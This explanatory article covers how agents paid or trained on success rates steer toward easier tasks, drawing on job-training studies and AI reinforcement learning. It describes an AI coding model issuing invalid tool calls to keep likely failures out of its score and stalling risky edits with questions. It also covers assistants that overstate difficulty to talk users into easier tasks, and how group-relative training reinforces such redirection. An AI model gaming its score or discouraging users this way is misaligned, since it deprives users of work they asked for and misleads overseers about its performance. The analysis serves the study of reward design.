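# Steering toward easier tasks by agents rewarded for success

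## What counts as steering toward easier tasks?

Someone working on another's behalf steers toward easier tasks when they change which tasks reach them, or which count toward their score, so that success comes more easily. This can happen wherever pay, reputation or training depends on a success rate, because a worker can raise that rate either by doing the work better or by getting easier work. Economists have studied the problem for decades in job-placement programmes. It now also applies to AI assistants, because developers train many of them by rewarding completed tasks. No published study appears to have measured the whole behaviour in an assistant, so the existing evidence covers only parts of it.

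Economists call the party who wants a task done the principal and the person, firm or AI system that does it the agent, and the two may want different things. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) describes a large example, the federal programme that trained disadvantaged Americans in the 1980s and 1990s under the Job Training Partnership Act. The federal government was the principal, and the states, about 620 local agencies and their contractors were its agents. Congress wanted training to raise people's employment and earnings above what they would have been without the programme. Nobody can directly observe how a trainee would have fared without it, and estimating this is slow and expensive, so the government tied bonuses only to how trainees fared shortly after the programme. An agency could therefore earn a bonus by enrolling people who would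 have found work anyway.

An outcome-based contract pays for results, such as a job placement, rather than for work done. Governments in several countries, including the Netherlands, have used such contracts for employment services. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Outcomes-Based Contracting Factsheet* (2026) warns officials about contracts with broad eligibility, such as one open to everyone aged 16 to 24 who received a youth benefit. Some of those people need little help and others need a great deal, so the provider has a reason to favour the first group. An agent's case mix is the distribution of difficulty among the cases it handles.

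AI assistants also receive a mix of easy and hard tasks, which varies with the user's skill. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used language models to label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. The most skilled users' tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. Signs of failure appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, since skilled users also push back more, which makes failures more visible. Even so, an assistant judged by its raw success rate would look better if its skilled users stopped using it.

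For an assistant, reinforcement learning plays the part of the contract. This kind of training makes a model's behaviour more likely when it earns reward and less likely when it does not. The reward can be as simple as a pass or a fail on each task. *SENTINEL*, a method for training customer-service agents, works roughly this way, and the trainer controls the mix of cases. Once an agent passes every attempt at a task, *SENTINEL* (2026) calls for a harder variant that the agent will sometimes fail. Steering requires that the agent's own words or choices can alter the task before anyone scores it, as they can in ordinary conversation with a user.

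### Four forms of steering

**Case selection**, also called cream skimming, creaming or cherry picking, means taking on the cases most likely to succeed and turning the others away. Barnow and Smith report that when a new law replaced the Job Training Partnership Act, the US Department of Labor found that some local agencies registered people based on their likelihood of success rather than their need. An assistant would do the same if it accepted every request to tidy a spreadsheet but declined to debug a large, unfamiliar program that it had a fair chance of fixing.

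**Parking** means accepting a hard case and then giving it little or no effort. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) discusses it in the Work Programme, a British scheme for the long-term unemployed. Officials allocated claimants to the main contractors at random, which left those firms little room to choose whom they took on, but some sorted people afterwards. One subcontractor described a traffic-light system in which staff saw "green" clients once or twice a week, while a "red" client might get a phone call once a month. An assistant does the same when it accepts a difficult research question, runs a single search and hands over a thin answer as though it had done real work. Agents that stop early do something similar.

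Time spent doesn't reliably show whether an agent has parked. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked AI agents to work on tasks for a set period. In 14 of 158 runs whose transcripts they could classify, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish and then slept. This is not parking, since the agent seems to have done the task first, but measuring only elapsed time would have counted the sleep as work.

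**Discouragement** means leading the principal to drop a hard request, for example by overstating its difficulty. The clearest human case comes from English schools, which are judged on published results and inspections rather than paid under a contract. "Off-rolling" means removing pupils from a school's register in the school's interest. The current definition from Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, in *Inspection info for state-funded schools for use from September 2026* covers pressuring parents to withdraw a child and pressuring students over 16 to abandon a course. In *Numbers alone can't tell us that off-rolling has taken place*, Ofsted adviser Dan Owen thought such cases exceptional but "still worryingly widespread", and said the motive was better results. An assistant would discourage a user by saying that moving a database would take weeks and probably lose data, when it could do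 the job one time in three.

**Substitution** means replacing the requested task with an easier one, with or without the principal's agreement. The American training programme at first judged agencies partly on cost per job placement. Many people in the field believed this pushed agencies to offer "quick fix" help with job searches instead of long courses, and the government dropped the measure in 1990. Providers of the long courses, who had an interest in the matter, were especially likely to believe this.

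*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) documents a closely related behavior in assistants, which it calls specification satisficing. A coding agent considers a design that meets a requirement, then commits to another that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one example, the agent had to write a function that repairs a partly failed result. It first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed, but settled on a design that could also overwrite other fields. This is substitution if the second design was also easier to deliver, which the definition of specification satisficing does not require.

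In conversation, the forms overlap. For example, an assistant that exaggerates how hard a request is and then offers a simple version is using discouragement to get the user to accept a substitute.

A model can learn to steer users toward easier tasks without planning to. Suppose that during training a few of its replies happen to overstate a difficulty, the user settles for less, and the grader passes the smaller task. Training then makes such replies more likely, whatever the model intends. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines deception by language models without requiring intent. A misleading signal counts as deceptive when the listener's response benefits the model, for instance through higher reward. The definition also covers information that the model withholds.

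### A worked example

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests, 50 easy and 50 hard. It solves 45 of the easy ones (90%) and 15 of the hard ones (30%), so its overall success rate is 60%.

Now suppose it talks 25 of the hard requests down to easy versions. On average it solves 67.5 of the resulting 75 easy tasks and 7.5 of the 25 hard ones, or 75 in all. Its reported success, which is successes divided by the tasks it was scored on, has risen to 75%, although it is no better at anything. Assigned success is successes on the original requests divided by all the original requests, including those dropped or changed. The assistant solved 45 easy and 7.5 hard requests as users first put them, so its assigned success has fallen from 60% to 52.5%.

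Users may still get something from the easier versions. If a solved hard task is worth 5 and any solved easy task is worth 1, the total value is 15 × 5 + 45 = 120 before the steering and 7.5 × 5 + 67.5 = 105 after it. The table gives the same calculation for the other forms, assuming that users get nothing when the assistant turns down their request, persuades them to drop it or puts it off.

| Treatment of 25 hard requests | Reported success | Assigned success | Value |
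|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted as asked | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Turned away, or dropped by discouraged users | 70% | 52.5% | 82.5 |
| Parked, and counted as failures | 52.5% | 52.5% | 82.5 |
| Parked, and left out of the score | 70% | 52.5% | 82.5 |
| Talked down to easy versions | 75% | 52.5% | 105 |

Unlike the other forms of steering, parking lowers the success rate unless the score omits the parked cases or the effort saved produces successes elsewhere. The American programme allowed agencies to omit such cases because it scored them only on people who had formally left. Barnow and Smith explain that an agency could keep an unplaced trainee enrolled long after the training ended, which kept the failure out of the figures until the government capped the delay at 90 days.

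Some agencies also helped people look for work without enrolling them, then enrolled those who found a job and recorded a placement. Evaluators at 12 sites interviewed people whom the programme had accepted but never enrolled, and found that 53% had received services. A smaller example comes from an English school. In January 2018, Discovery Academy moved ten pupils in their final exam year to another provider's register, according to an inspection report quoted by Tes, an education news outlet. The pupils were then missing from the school's published results. In both settings, measuring assigned success would have kept these people in the denominator.

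### What steering is not

Faking success means making a failed task look solved, as when a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails. When an agent steers toward easier tasks, every recorded success can be real. An auditor who checked only the finished work would find nothing wrong, because the loss is in requests that were never recorded.

Deliberate underperformance on a test, often called sandbagging, lowers a score, while steering raises it. The two can look alike in a single conversation, since a request that the assistant sets aside also gets less than its best effort. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage on hidden underperformance from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude either to do its best or to make clear where it is falling short. An assistant that set a request aside and passed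 off the result as its best work would break that rule.

Claude refuses for safety because of the harm a task might do, whereas case selection means declining a task because of the chance of failing at it. The same passage lets Claude keep its reasons for declining to itself, provided it is open about the fact that it is not helping, so a single unexplained refusal could be either. Over many requests, safety refusals should become more common as potential harm increases, and case selection as difficulty increases.

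Flattery influences the user's judgment without changing the task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) produced a mildly flattering assistant by telling it to lead with agreement and avoid blunt correction. Given an overambitious request, such an assistant would probably encourage the user, while a discouraging one would find problems with the request. Both habits might earn good ratings, so training on user approval could produce either.

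### The line between steering and honest advice

Advice against a hard request is often good. Some tasks are infeasible, and sometimes a simple script would meet the user's needs as well as a complicated one. An assistant that points this out saves the user time and also raises its own success rate. The advice is honest if it is accurate and the assistant would have given it even if it weren't rewarded for success.

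An assistant can steer users toward easier tasks without saying anything false. Suppose it mentions simpler alternatives only when the original request is likely to fail, and never when the request is easy but unnecessary. Each suggestion may be true, but the pattern helps the assistant's score. A false statement, on the other hand, is not proof of steering. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three AI agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them and timed the work in separate runs. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high, and GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated about threefold on average. The experiment had no user to discourage, and the agents stood to gain nothing in it from a high forecast. Error is the simpler explanation, although a user who heard the same forecast might well give up.

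Ofsted judges whether a pupil's removal from a school's roll counts as off-rolling by asking whose interest it serves. *What is off-rolling, and how does Ofsted look at it on inspection?* (Owen, 2019) excludes a parent's free choice to educate a child at home and a move to another school that genuinely benefits the pupil. A reader of that post raised a harder case, in which a school with no wish to lose a child tells the parents candidly that the child risks exclusion, and they move the child elsewhere. Ofsted replied that a move without coercion is not off-rolling, but that schools must never use the threat of exclusion to bring one about. The school's register looks the same whether or not there was coercion, but inspectors can question the head teacher about whose interest the move served. For a model, it is easier to ask what advice it would give under a different reward, since a developer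 can change the reward and check the result.

A fall in assigned success doesn't prove steering either. In the worked example, a hard request is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the user on average and its easy version 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the user loses by switching. If a solved hard task were worth less than 3, the user would gain. Probably only the user knows that value. An honest assistant can give the true odds, 30% against 90%, and let the user choose. If 25 users then chose the easy version, assigned success would still drop to 52.5%. Truthfully telling a user that a request is infeasible doesn't lower assigned success, because the request had no chance of succeeding.

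## When does a reward for success make steering pay?

An agent gains from steering only if its reward rises when its tasks get easier, which depends on what the contract or training procedure measures. Two economics papers from the early 1990s describe the general problem.

### Rewards that cover part of the job

Standard theories of incentive pay assumed that the agent had a single task. Paying more for results increased effort, and the main drawback was that it exposed the agent to risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent with several tasks that compete for attention. The principal cares about all of them but can measure only some, and raising the pay for a measured task draws attention away from the rest. In one of the paper's examples, opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to drill the basic skills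 in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In the simplest version, an agent divides effort between two tasks and finds an hour on either equally tiring. The agent will work on both only if an extra hour earns the same on each. If the principal cannot measure the second task, extra work on it earns nothing, so the agent will work on both only if extra work on the first earns nothing too. The best contract may then be a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-remodelling contractor when the owner can measure the contractor's punctuality but not their care, assuming that a job done without care is worth nothing and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. A developer can't copy this solution in reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every response.

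*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies pay based on a measure that differs from the principal's aim. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result, even when the agent doesn't mind risk, and the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the aim. In Baker's model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent acts in circumstances that the principal cannot tell apart, and puts too much effort into some and too little into others. Difficulty can be one of those circumstances. An easy success raises the success rate as much as a hard one does, but the user in the earlier worked example gets 1 from the easy success and 5 from the hard one.

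The American job-training programme had this kind of mismatch because it rewarded trainees' later outcomes rather than their gains from training. Such a reward encourages cream skimming, which means favouring the applicants with the best prospects. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) shows that this need not hurt the public. If those applicants also benefit most from training, enrolling them first is efficient, though it may still be unfair.

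### What steering requires

Suppose an agent has a chance p(hard) of completing a hard request and p(easy) of completing an easier version. A success earns it w(hard) or w(easy), and steering costs it c, perhaps in effort or an annoyed user. Replacing the hard request pays when

p(easy) × w(easy) − c > p(hard) × w(hard).

In the worked example, the chance of success was 90% with steering and 30% with an honest attempt. If every success earns a reward of 1, the agent can expect 0.3 from an honest attempt and 0.9 from steering, minus whatever it loses by steering. It does better by steering if that loss is less than 0.6.

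This result depends on the agent getting the same reward for succeeding at a hard task as at an easy one. If a hard success earned three times as much, the two options would earn the same on average, before any deductions. If the rewards matched the user's values of 5 for the hard task and 1 for the easy one, the agent would do best by trying the hard task.

The agent must also be able to influence which tasks count. How much it gains by turning a task away depends on whether it is rewarded for its success rate or its number of successes. An agent with a 60% success rate raises that rate by dropping any task it has less than a 60% chance of completing. If each success earns a fixed reward, dropping a task with a 30% chance of success loses the agent 30% of that reward on average, unless it uses the time on something better. Substituting an easier task for a harder one increases the agent's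 expected reward under both schemes.

An agent gains from turning requests away only if it can predict difficulty to some extent. Turning away 25 of the 100 requests at random would leave the expected success rate at 60%. The rate would rise to 70% if all 25 were hard and to 66% if only 20 were. Substitution requires less foresight, because an assistant that offered everyone a simple version of what they asked for would raise its success rate without judging the difficulty of any request.

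### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive can exist without affecting what a model learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. A training method *reveals* the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hides* it otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

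Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict, the system could raise its score by driving the others away. This would be an auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Training that looks only at the current prediction hides the incentive, because the benefit comes later. In their small simulations, an outer process that compared several recommenders over time and copied the best could reveal it. Even then, the learner might not pursue the incentive if it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

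An assistant can benefit from steering in the same conversation or in later ones. If it talks a user into an easier task and then completes that task, the reward for that conversation goes up, and ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce the words that persuaded the user. If a discouraged user stops bringing hard requests, the assistant can succeed more often in later conversations. Training that scores each conversation separately won't credit the discouraging reply for those successes, so the incentive stays hidden. A developer who chose between versions of an assistant by their success rates with real users over several weeks could reveal the incentive by favoring versions that discourage hard requests.

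These distinctions affect how to read a negative result. An assistant that doesn't steer in a test may have had no incentive to steer, its training may have hidden the incentive, or it may never have tried a reply that worked. In the last case, more training could change the result. Removing the incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, which may still occur by accident.

### Which request does the scorer grade?

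Within a conversation, the incentive to steer depends mainly on whether the scorer judges success on the original request or the revised one. With the probabilities from the worked example, redirecting the user gets an average reward of 0.9 if the scorer uses the revised request, compared with 0.3 for an honest attempt. If the scorer uses the original request, redirecting gets no reward and an honest attempt still gets 0.3.

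The user may refuse the easier version. Under revised-request grading, asking still doesn't lower the assistant's average reward, since it can fall back on the hard task and its 30% chance of success. If persuasion worked one time in ten, the average reward would rise from 0.30 to 0.36. Under original-request grading, the same persuasion would lower it to 0.27.

A scorer may also apply the wrong rule by mistake, for instance when a language model grades a conversation after reading only its end. If this happens in a share q of redirected conversations, redirecting earns 0.9q on average, which beats an honest attempt once q exceeds one third. This threshold is lower for harder tasks, falling to about 6% for a task that the assistant completes only 5% of the time.

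### Four ways of training

**Fixed single prompts** give the model little room to steer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes it as learning from the result of a program's check, such as a unit test or an exact-match comparison. The model answers once, and the program compares the answer with a stored standard. The model earns zero if it explains that the problem is too hard or solves an easier one instead. Setting the problem aside doesn't help either, because the model can't put the saved effort into another problem. Steering can work when the check covers only part of the request. For example, a coding model can leave out a requirement that no test covers without losing any reward.

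**Conversations with a simulated user** give the model more influence. A simulated user is a language model that plays the user while developers train or test an assistant. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The assistant and the simulated user take turns until the task ends or they reach a limit. The developers collect a group of whole conversations for each task, reward them and adjust only the assistant. Each message from the user depends on what the assistant has just said, so the assistant can in principle talk the user into an easier task.

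Several 2026 systems remove the incentive to steer users toward easier tasks by grading the original goal. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 or 0 based on the final state of a database, such as an airline's reservations. *LOGIGEN* (2026) fixes the correct final state before the conversation begins and hides it from the assistant. If a customer wants a refund and the assistant talks them into a voucher, the final state is wrong and the assistant's success score is zero.

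These systems grade the original goal, which the user may reveal gradually rather than in the first message. *LOGIGEN* also tags about 3,200 of its tasks as involving fallbacks, where the customer wants one thing, will accept a second if the first fails, and will negotiate if both fail. An assistant that uses such a fallback at the right point can still earn full marks. This works because someone wrote down the customer's preferences in advance, which nobody does for a real user.

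Other conversational rewards are less strict. Both *LOGIGEN* and Zhao and colleagues can check a database, but many conversations leave no such record. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes rewards ranging from a single task-success signal to separate models that score aspects of the user's behaviour, including emotional responses. If the reward depends on how content the simulated user seems at the end, an assistant can earn it by lowering the user's expectations.

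An assistant still has some reason to influence the user when its task is fixed. *LOGIGEN* compared assistants trained with a predictable simulated user and with a more varied one. Those trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training but did worse on a separate benchmark. The paper suggests that they had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from that user. This isn't steering as defined here, since the task stayed the same, but it would take similar skills.

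Simulated users are also easier to work with than people. Phan and colleagues found that one assistant, built on GPT-5.5, succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blanked out about 40% of the sentences in the simulated user's replies, and one trained assistant's success rate on retail tasks fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. An assistant would therefore succeed more often if it could avoid unclear users, but in this kind of training the developers assign its users.

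**Feedback from live users** usually comes without a stored goal. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model partly on how customers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this can produce a new version as often as every five hours. They judge improvements partly by whether edits stay in the user's code and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. Both measures concern what the assistant delivered, which may be less than the user first wanted.

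Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which the model Composer learned to avoid work it was likely to get wrong. Composer acts on a user's files by issuing commands known as tool calls. Training originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those tasks out of its score. The team stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

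The company's blog post describes the broken calls as deliberate, but the result doesn't require intent. A discarded example produces no update, so training never rewarded the broken calls directly. Genuine attempts at those tasks probably kept failing and became rarer, so broken calls made up a larger share of the model's responses. The post doesn't give the rate of broken calls, but it is still direct evidence that a model in commercial use responded to an incentive to keep likely failures out of its score. Neither case involved persuading a user to want something easier.

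Jackson and colleagues argue that live users offer some protection, because people who are trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. That holds for broken calls and endless questions, which annoy people. The argument is less convincing when a model discourages users from hard tasks, because a user who believes a job would take weeks has no reason to complain when the assistant suggests a smaller one.

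**Fine-tuning on successful transcripts** means training a model to imitate conversations that succeeded. *LOGIGEN* does this before reinforcement learning. It keeps only conversations that reach the preset final state, which normally excludes those where the agent steered the user toward an easier task.

A filter that accepted revised requests would make redirection more common. Suppose an assistant redirects a tenth of its hard requests by chance. The filter keeps 90% of those conversations and 30% of the honest attempts, so redirected conversations make up a quarter of what remains. If the next model copies that mixture and the developers repeat the process, the share rises to a half, then three quarters, then 90%. The filter triples the odds of redirection each time, even if no one explicitly rewards it.

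Even a strict filter changes the mix of tasks a model trains on. In the worked example, half the requests were hard but only 15 of the 60 successes were, so hard tasks would make up a smaller share of the training data than of the requests. The model would get less practice with hard tasks, but it would have no incentive to avoid them.

### Why the hardest tasks reinforce steering most

Many of these systems use group-relative training, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Bay and Yearick (2026) describe its calculation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The model answers a prompt several times, often eight, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of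 the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

Suppose a hard request produces eight conversations. In seven, the assistant makes an honest attempt and fails. In the other, it redirects the user and the scorer records a success. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The redirected conversation gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each honest attempt gets about −0.38. The basic method applies the +2.65 to everything the assistant wrote in the redirected conversation, including the words that redirected the user.

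In general, if k of G responses succeed, each success gets √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). For a group of eight:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of a success without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 |

A lone success on a hard task therefore gets more than two and a half times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. This helps the model learn from rare successes when they are real, but a conversation that succeeds because the model steered it to an easier task gets the same increase.

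Bay and Yearick also show that the update from the prompt as a whole is largest when half the group succeeds. They measure it as 0.5 for four successes out of eight and about 0.33 for one. This doesn't weaken the push towards redirection, because the four successes share the 0.5, at 0.125 each, while a lone success receives the whole 0.33.

The harder the task, the more likely the redirected attempt is to be the only success. If each honest attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding, all seven fail about 8% of the time, compared with about 70% if each has a 5% chance. On moderately hard tasks, then, at least one honest attempt usually succeeds too and receives the same advantage as the redirected one, although redirection still succeeds more often.

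Two common variants of GRPO don't remove the problem. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the group's standard deviation, which reduces the advantage of a lone success to 0.88, still more than the 0.5 in an evenly split group. DAPO discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, because they provide no training signal, but one redirected success keeps a group of failures in the training data. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that, on very hard prompts, the group calculation severely understates the true advantage of a success. With eight responses the advantage can't exceed 2.65, while a calculation based on a true success rate of 1% would give about 10. Correcting the bias would therefore make training reinforce a rare success more strongly, whether or not the agent achieved it honestly.

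When all eight attempts at a task fail, the success reward provides no training signal, so the agent learns only from any secondary reward. Zhao and colleagues add a smaller reward for the user's next reaction, which is +1 if the user confirms a proposal and −1 if the user challenges it or changes their mind. Suppose that on a task that looks impossible, seven users challenge the assistant and one confirms a lesser fix. Reactions can get up to half the weight, so the confirmed proposal could get an advantage of about +1.3 even though the task failed. Openly persuading the user to change the goal could lower the assistant's reward, since a change of mind counts as −1. The added reward raised average success on the original goals by 5.9 and 10.2 percentage points in two sizes of model, so any such side effect was smaller than the benefit.

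*LOGIGEN* has a secondary penalty that could favour parking. The penalty applies to steps that break a rule or move the database further from its target, but not to steps that change nothing. If every attempt at a task fails, an assistant would therefore receive the smallest penalty by trying as little as possible.

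## Do people and firms paid by results choose easier cases?

Economists have looked for steering in job training, addiction treatment and heart surgery, mostly by studying which cases people and firms took on. They usually found some once pay or reputation came to depend on results, but the average shift toward easier cases was often small, and some of it may have helped the trainees and patients.

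### Job training in the United States

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the federal government chose the measures of success, and each state's governor decided how local agencies could gain or lose money based on them. Cragg (1995), in *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting*, used the differences between states to look for cream skimming.

People choose whether to apply for training, so comparing trainees with other eligible people isn't enough to show how agencies select trainees. For example, someone with a good work record gives up more wages by training and may not apply. Cragg needed something that changed the agencies' incentives without changing who applied, and argued that the governors' rules came close to doing this.

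Cragg took the rules, such as how many standards an agency had to pass before it won an award, from a 1986 survey of state administrators. The data on trainees came from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows young Americans over many years and included 467 people who had enrolled under the Act or the programme before it. Cragg's main measure was work experience, the share of time since leaving school that a person had spent working. Local staff could find this out, but the federal formula that adjusted agencies' targets to reflect the trainees they served did not include it.

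Agencies that had to pass more standards tended to enrol people with more work experience. Cragg illustrates the size of the effect with black men in their early twenties who had dropped out of high school. In states with low unemployment and weak incentives, men who had worked 10% of the time since school were 2.8 times as likely to enrol as men who had worked 60% of it. In similar states with strong incentives, the less experienced men were only 2.3 times as likely to enrol.

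Other results make this look less certain. The ratio didn't change with incentives where unemployment was high. In low-unemployment states that heard appeals from agencies with unusual difficulties, it rose from 2.9 to 3.3 instead of falling. The size of the awards and the rule for punishing failure explained little. Cragg also detected no change in average selection when the Act replaced the earlier programme, which had no performance incentives.

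Cragg also asked whether it mattered that agencies favoured experienced people. Annual earnings rose by about $2,100 more among inexperienced trainees than among experienced ones, so the agencies were favouring people who gained less. But earnings also rose by $1,100 to $2,700 more in states with strong incentives, although this difference could have been due to chance. In Cragg's simulation, the better results from strong incentives outweighed the loss from selection. All these figures compare earnings before and after training, so they include any rise that would have happened without the programme, and people who have barely worked have the most room for such a rise.

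In 2002 Heckman and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. At 16 of the programme's training centres, a lottery decided which accepted applicants could use the programme's services and which had to go without for 18 months. The difference in later earnings between the two groups is the gain from access to the programme.

They first asked whether the programme's measures of success identified the people who gained most. The experiment gives average gains for groups, not for individuals, so they formed 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling and welfare receipt. They then compared each group's gain over 18 and 30 months with its wages and employment around the end of the programme. The relationship was usually weak and often negative. In one comparison, each extra dollar of hourly wage at exit was associated with a $465 larger gain over 18 months, but the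 estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero, and the wage explained only 3% of the variation between groups. This may be partly because training encourages some people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

Choosing applicants with good short-run prospects therefore did not mean choosing either those who would gain most or those who would gain least. To estimate the cost of cream skimming, Heckman and colleagues assumed that training would not change how people ranked by earnings. They could then compare the median earner with access to the programme to the median earner without it, and likewise at every other point in the distribution.

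*Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) estimates that, among women, the gain was zero up to the 20th percentile, where people had no earnings in either group. From there to the 90th percentile, it was fairly constant at about $800 over 18 months, and it was higher at the top. The pattern for men was similar but less regular. On these figures, enrolling a woman at the 80th percentile instead of one at the 30th would have barely changed the total benefit, and reserving places for the bottom fifth would have reduced it. The chapter concludes that cream skimming may even have produced a small gain in efficiency.

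That conclusion depends partly on the assumption about order, which the experiment can't test. A second analysis without that assumption compared average gains between groups and found few clear differences, but the samples were too small to rule out sizeable ones. Women on welfare, who had lower expected earnings, gained more on some measures, which suggests a slight loss from cream skimming.

Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream skimming in this programme can be opposed only on grounds of fairness. That conclusion depends on hard and easy cases bringing similar gains, which isn't true of every kind of work. In the earlier worked example, a solved hard task was worth five times as much as an easy one.

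Selection can raise a measured success rate even where it does little harm. Heckman and colleagues cite a study of Tennessee which estimated that the job-placement rate would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had taken part at random. Some of that gap reflects who wanted training, so it probably overstates how much the agencies' selection raised the rate.

Staff don't always follow the incentive. At the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with lower predicted earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the worst off. This was only one centre, and the incentive on its staff was indirect. A successful centre could add as much as 20% to 30% to its budget, but it couldn't pay the money out as bonuses.

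### Dutch contracts that paid only for placements

Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, studied a much stronger incentive. The Dutch benefit administration paid private firms to help unemployed and disabled people back to work. In 2002, almost all its contracts paid about half the fee as a fixed amount and half when a client found a job. The government then moved towards contracts that paid only for placements, which covered 35% of new clients in 2003 and 55% in 2005. The study covers 243,830 clients assigned to firms between 2002 and 2005, including 50,469 under placement-only contracts.

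The change matters most for clients who are unlikely to find work. Suppose a firm can earn up to €4,000 for each client and spends €1,000 to serve each one. If a client has a 20% chance of finding a job, the firm receives an average of €2,400 under the half-and-half contract, for a profit of €1,400. Under the contract that pays only for placements, it receives an average of €800, for a loss of €200.

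The administration left firms little room to act on this. It sorted clients into groups by type and region, fixed the payment terms before firms bid, and didn't tell bidders which individuals they would get. After winning a contract, a firm had to contact each client and draw up a plan. It could send back any number of people it considered unsuitable, but a firm that did this often was less likely to win more work.

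Firms sent back only 2.2% of clients. Another 13.6% weren't sent back but never started. Some had already found a job, and in other cases the administration hadn't approved a plan. Koning and Heinrich attribute these failures to start mainly to clients, but they point out that a programme can put people off in ways that are recorded as the person's own decision.

Clients under full payment found jobs more often (42.9% compared with 31.6%). Most of this gap arose because the administration used the new contracts mainly for people with good prospects, not because of incentives. Koning and Heinrich therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time among client types that moved to full payment with the change among types that did not. The design assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and that the people within each type stayed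 similar. It reduces the apparent effect on job placement from 11.3 percentage points to 2.1.

The table shows the estimated effects of full payment in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. An effect at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | All clients | Groups under 50 | Groups of 50 or more | Unemployed | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
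| Returned by the firm | 0.6 (0.4) | 1.2 (0.4) | 0.4 (0.4) | −0.1 (0.2) | 1.4 (0.2) |
| Never started | 2.3 (1.4) | 5.1 (2.4) | 1.6 (1.2) | −0.1 (1.2) | 5.5 (1.9) |
| Found a job | 2.1 (1.0) | −0.1 (1.7) | 2.7 (0.9) | 2.8 (1.1) | 1.2 (1.7) |
| Job of 6 to 12 months | 2.8 (0.9) | 1.5 (1.1) | 3.1 (0.9) | 2.3 (0.9) | 3.3 (0.8) |
| Job of over 12 months | −0.6 (0.7) | −1.6 (1.1) | −0.4 (0.6) | 0.5 (0.4) | −2.1 (1.2) |

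Across all clients, the effect on returns is about one extra person in 175, and it could be zero. It fell to just 0.07 percentage points when Koning and Heinrich let the two sets of clients follow different trends. The effect on the share of people who never started was larger, between 2.1 and 3.0 percentage points depending on the method, but only the highest estimate was significant at the 5% level.

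A firm could lose future contracts because of returns, but clients who never started did not count against it. If firms were selecting clients, they had good reason to do it before clients started, which would be discouragement in the sense used here. The records don't show whether clients who never started were discouraged or had found work first.

Koning and Heinrich expected more selection where a firm carried more risk, and small groups are riskier. If each client has a 34% chance of finding a job, the placement rate typically varies by about 15 percentage points either way in a group of 10 and by about 5 points in a group of 100. The estimates of selection are higher for groups of fewer than 50 clients, but the gap between small and large groups is uncertain. For clients who never started, the gap is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 if the two estimates are independent.

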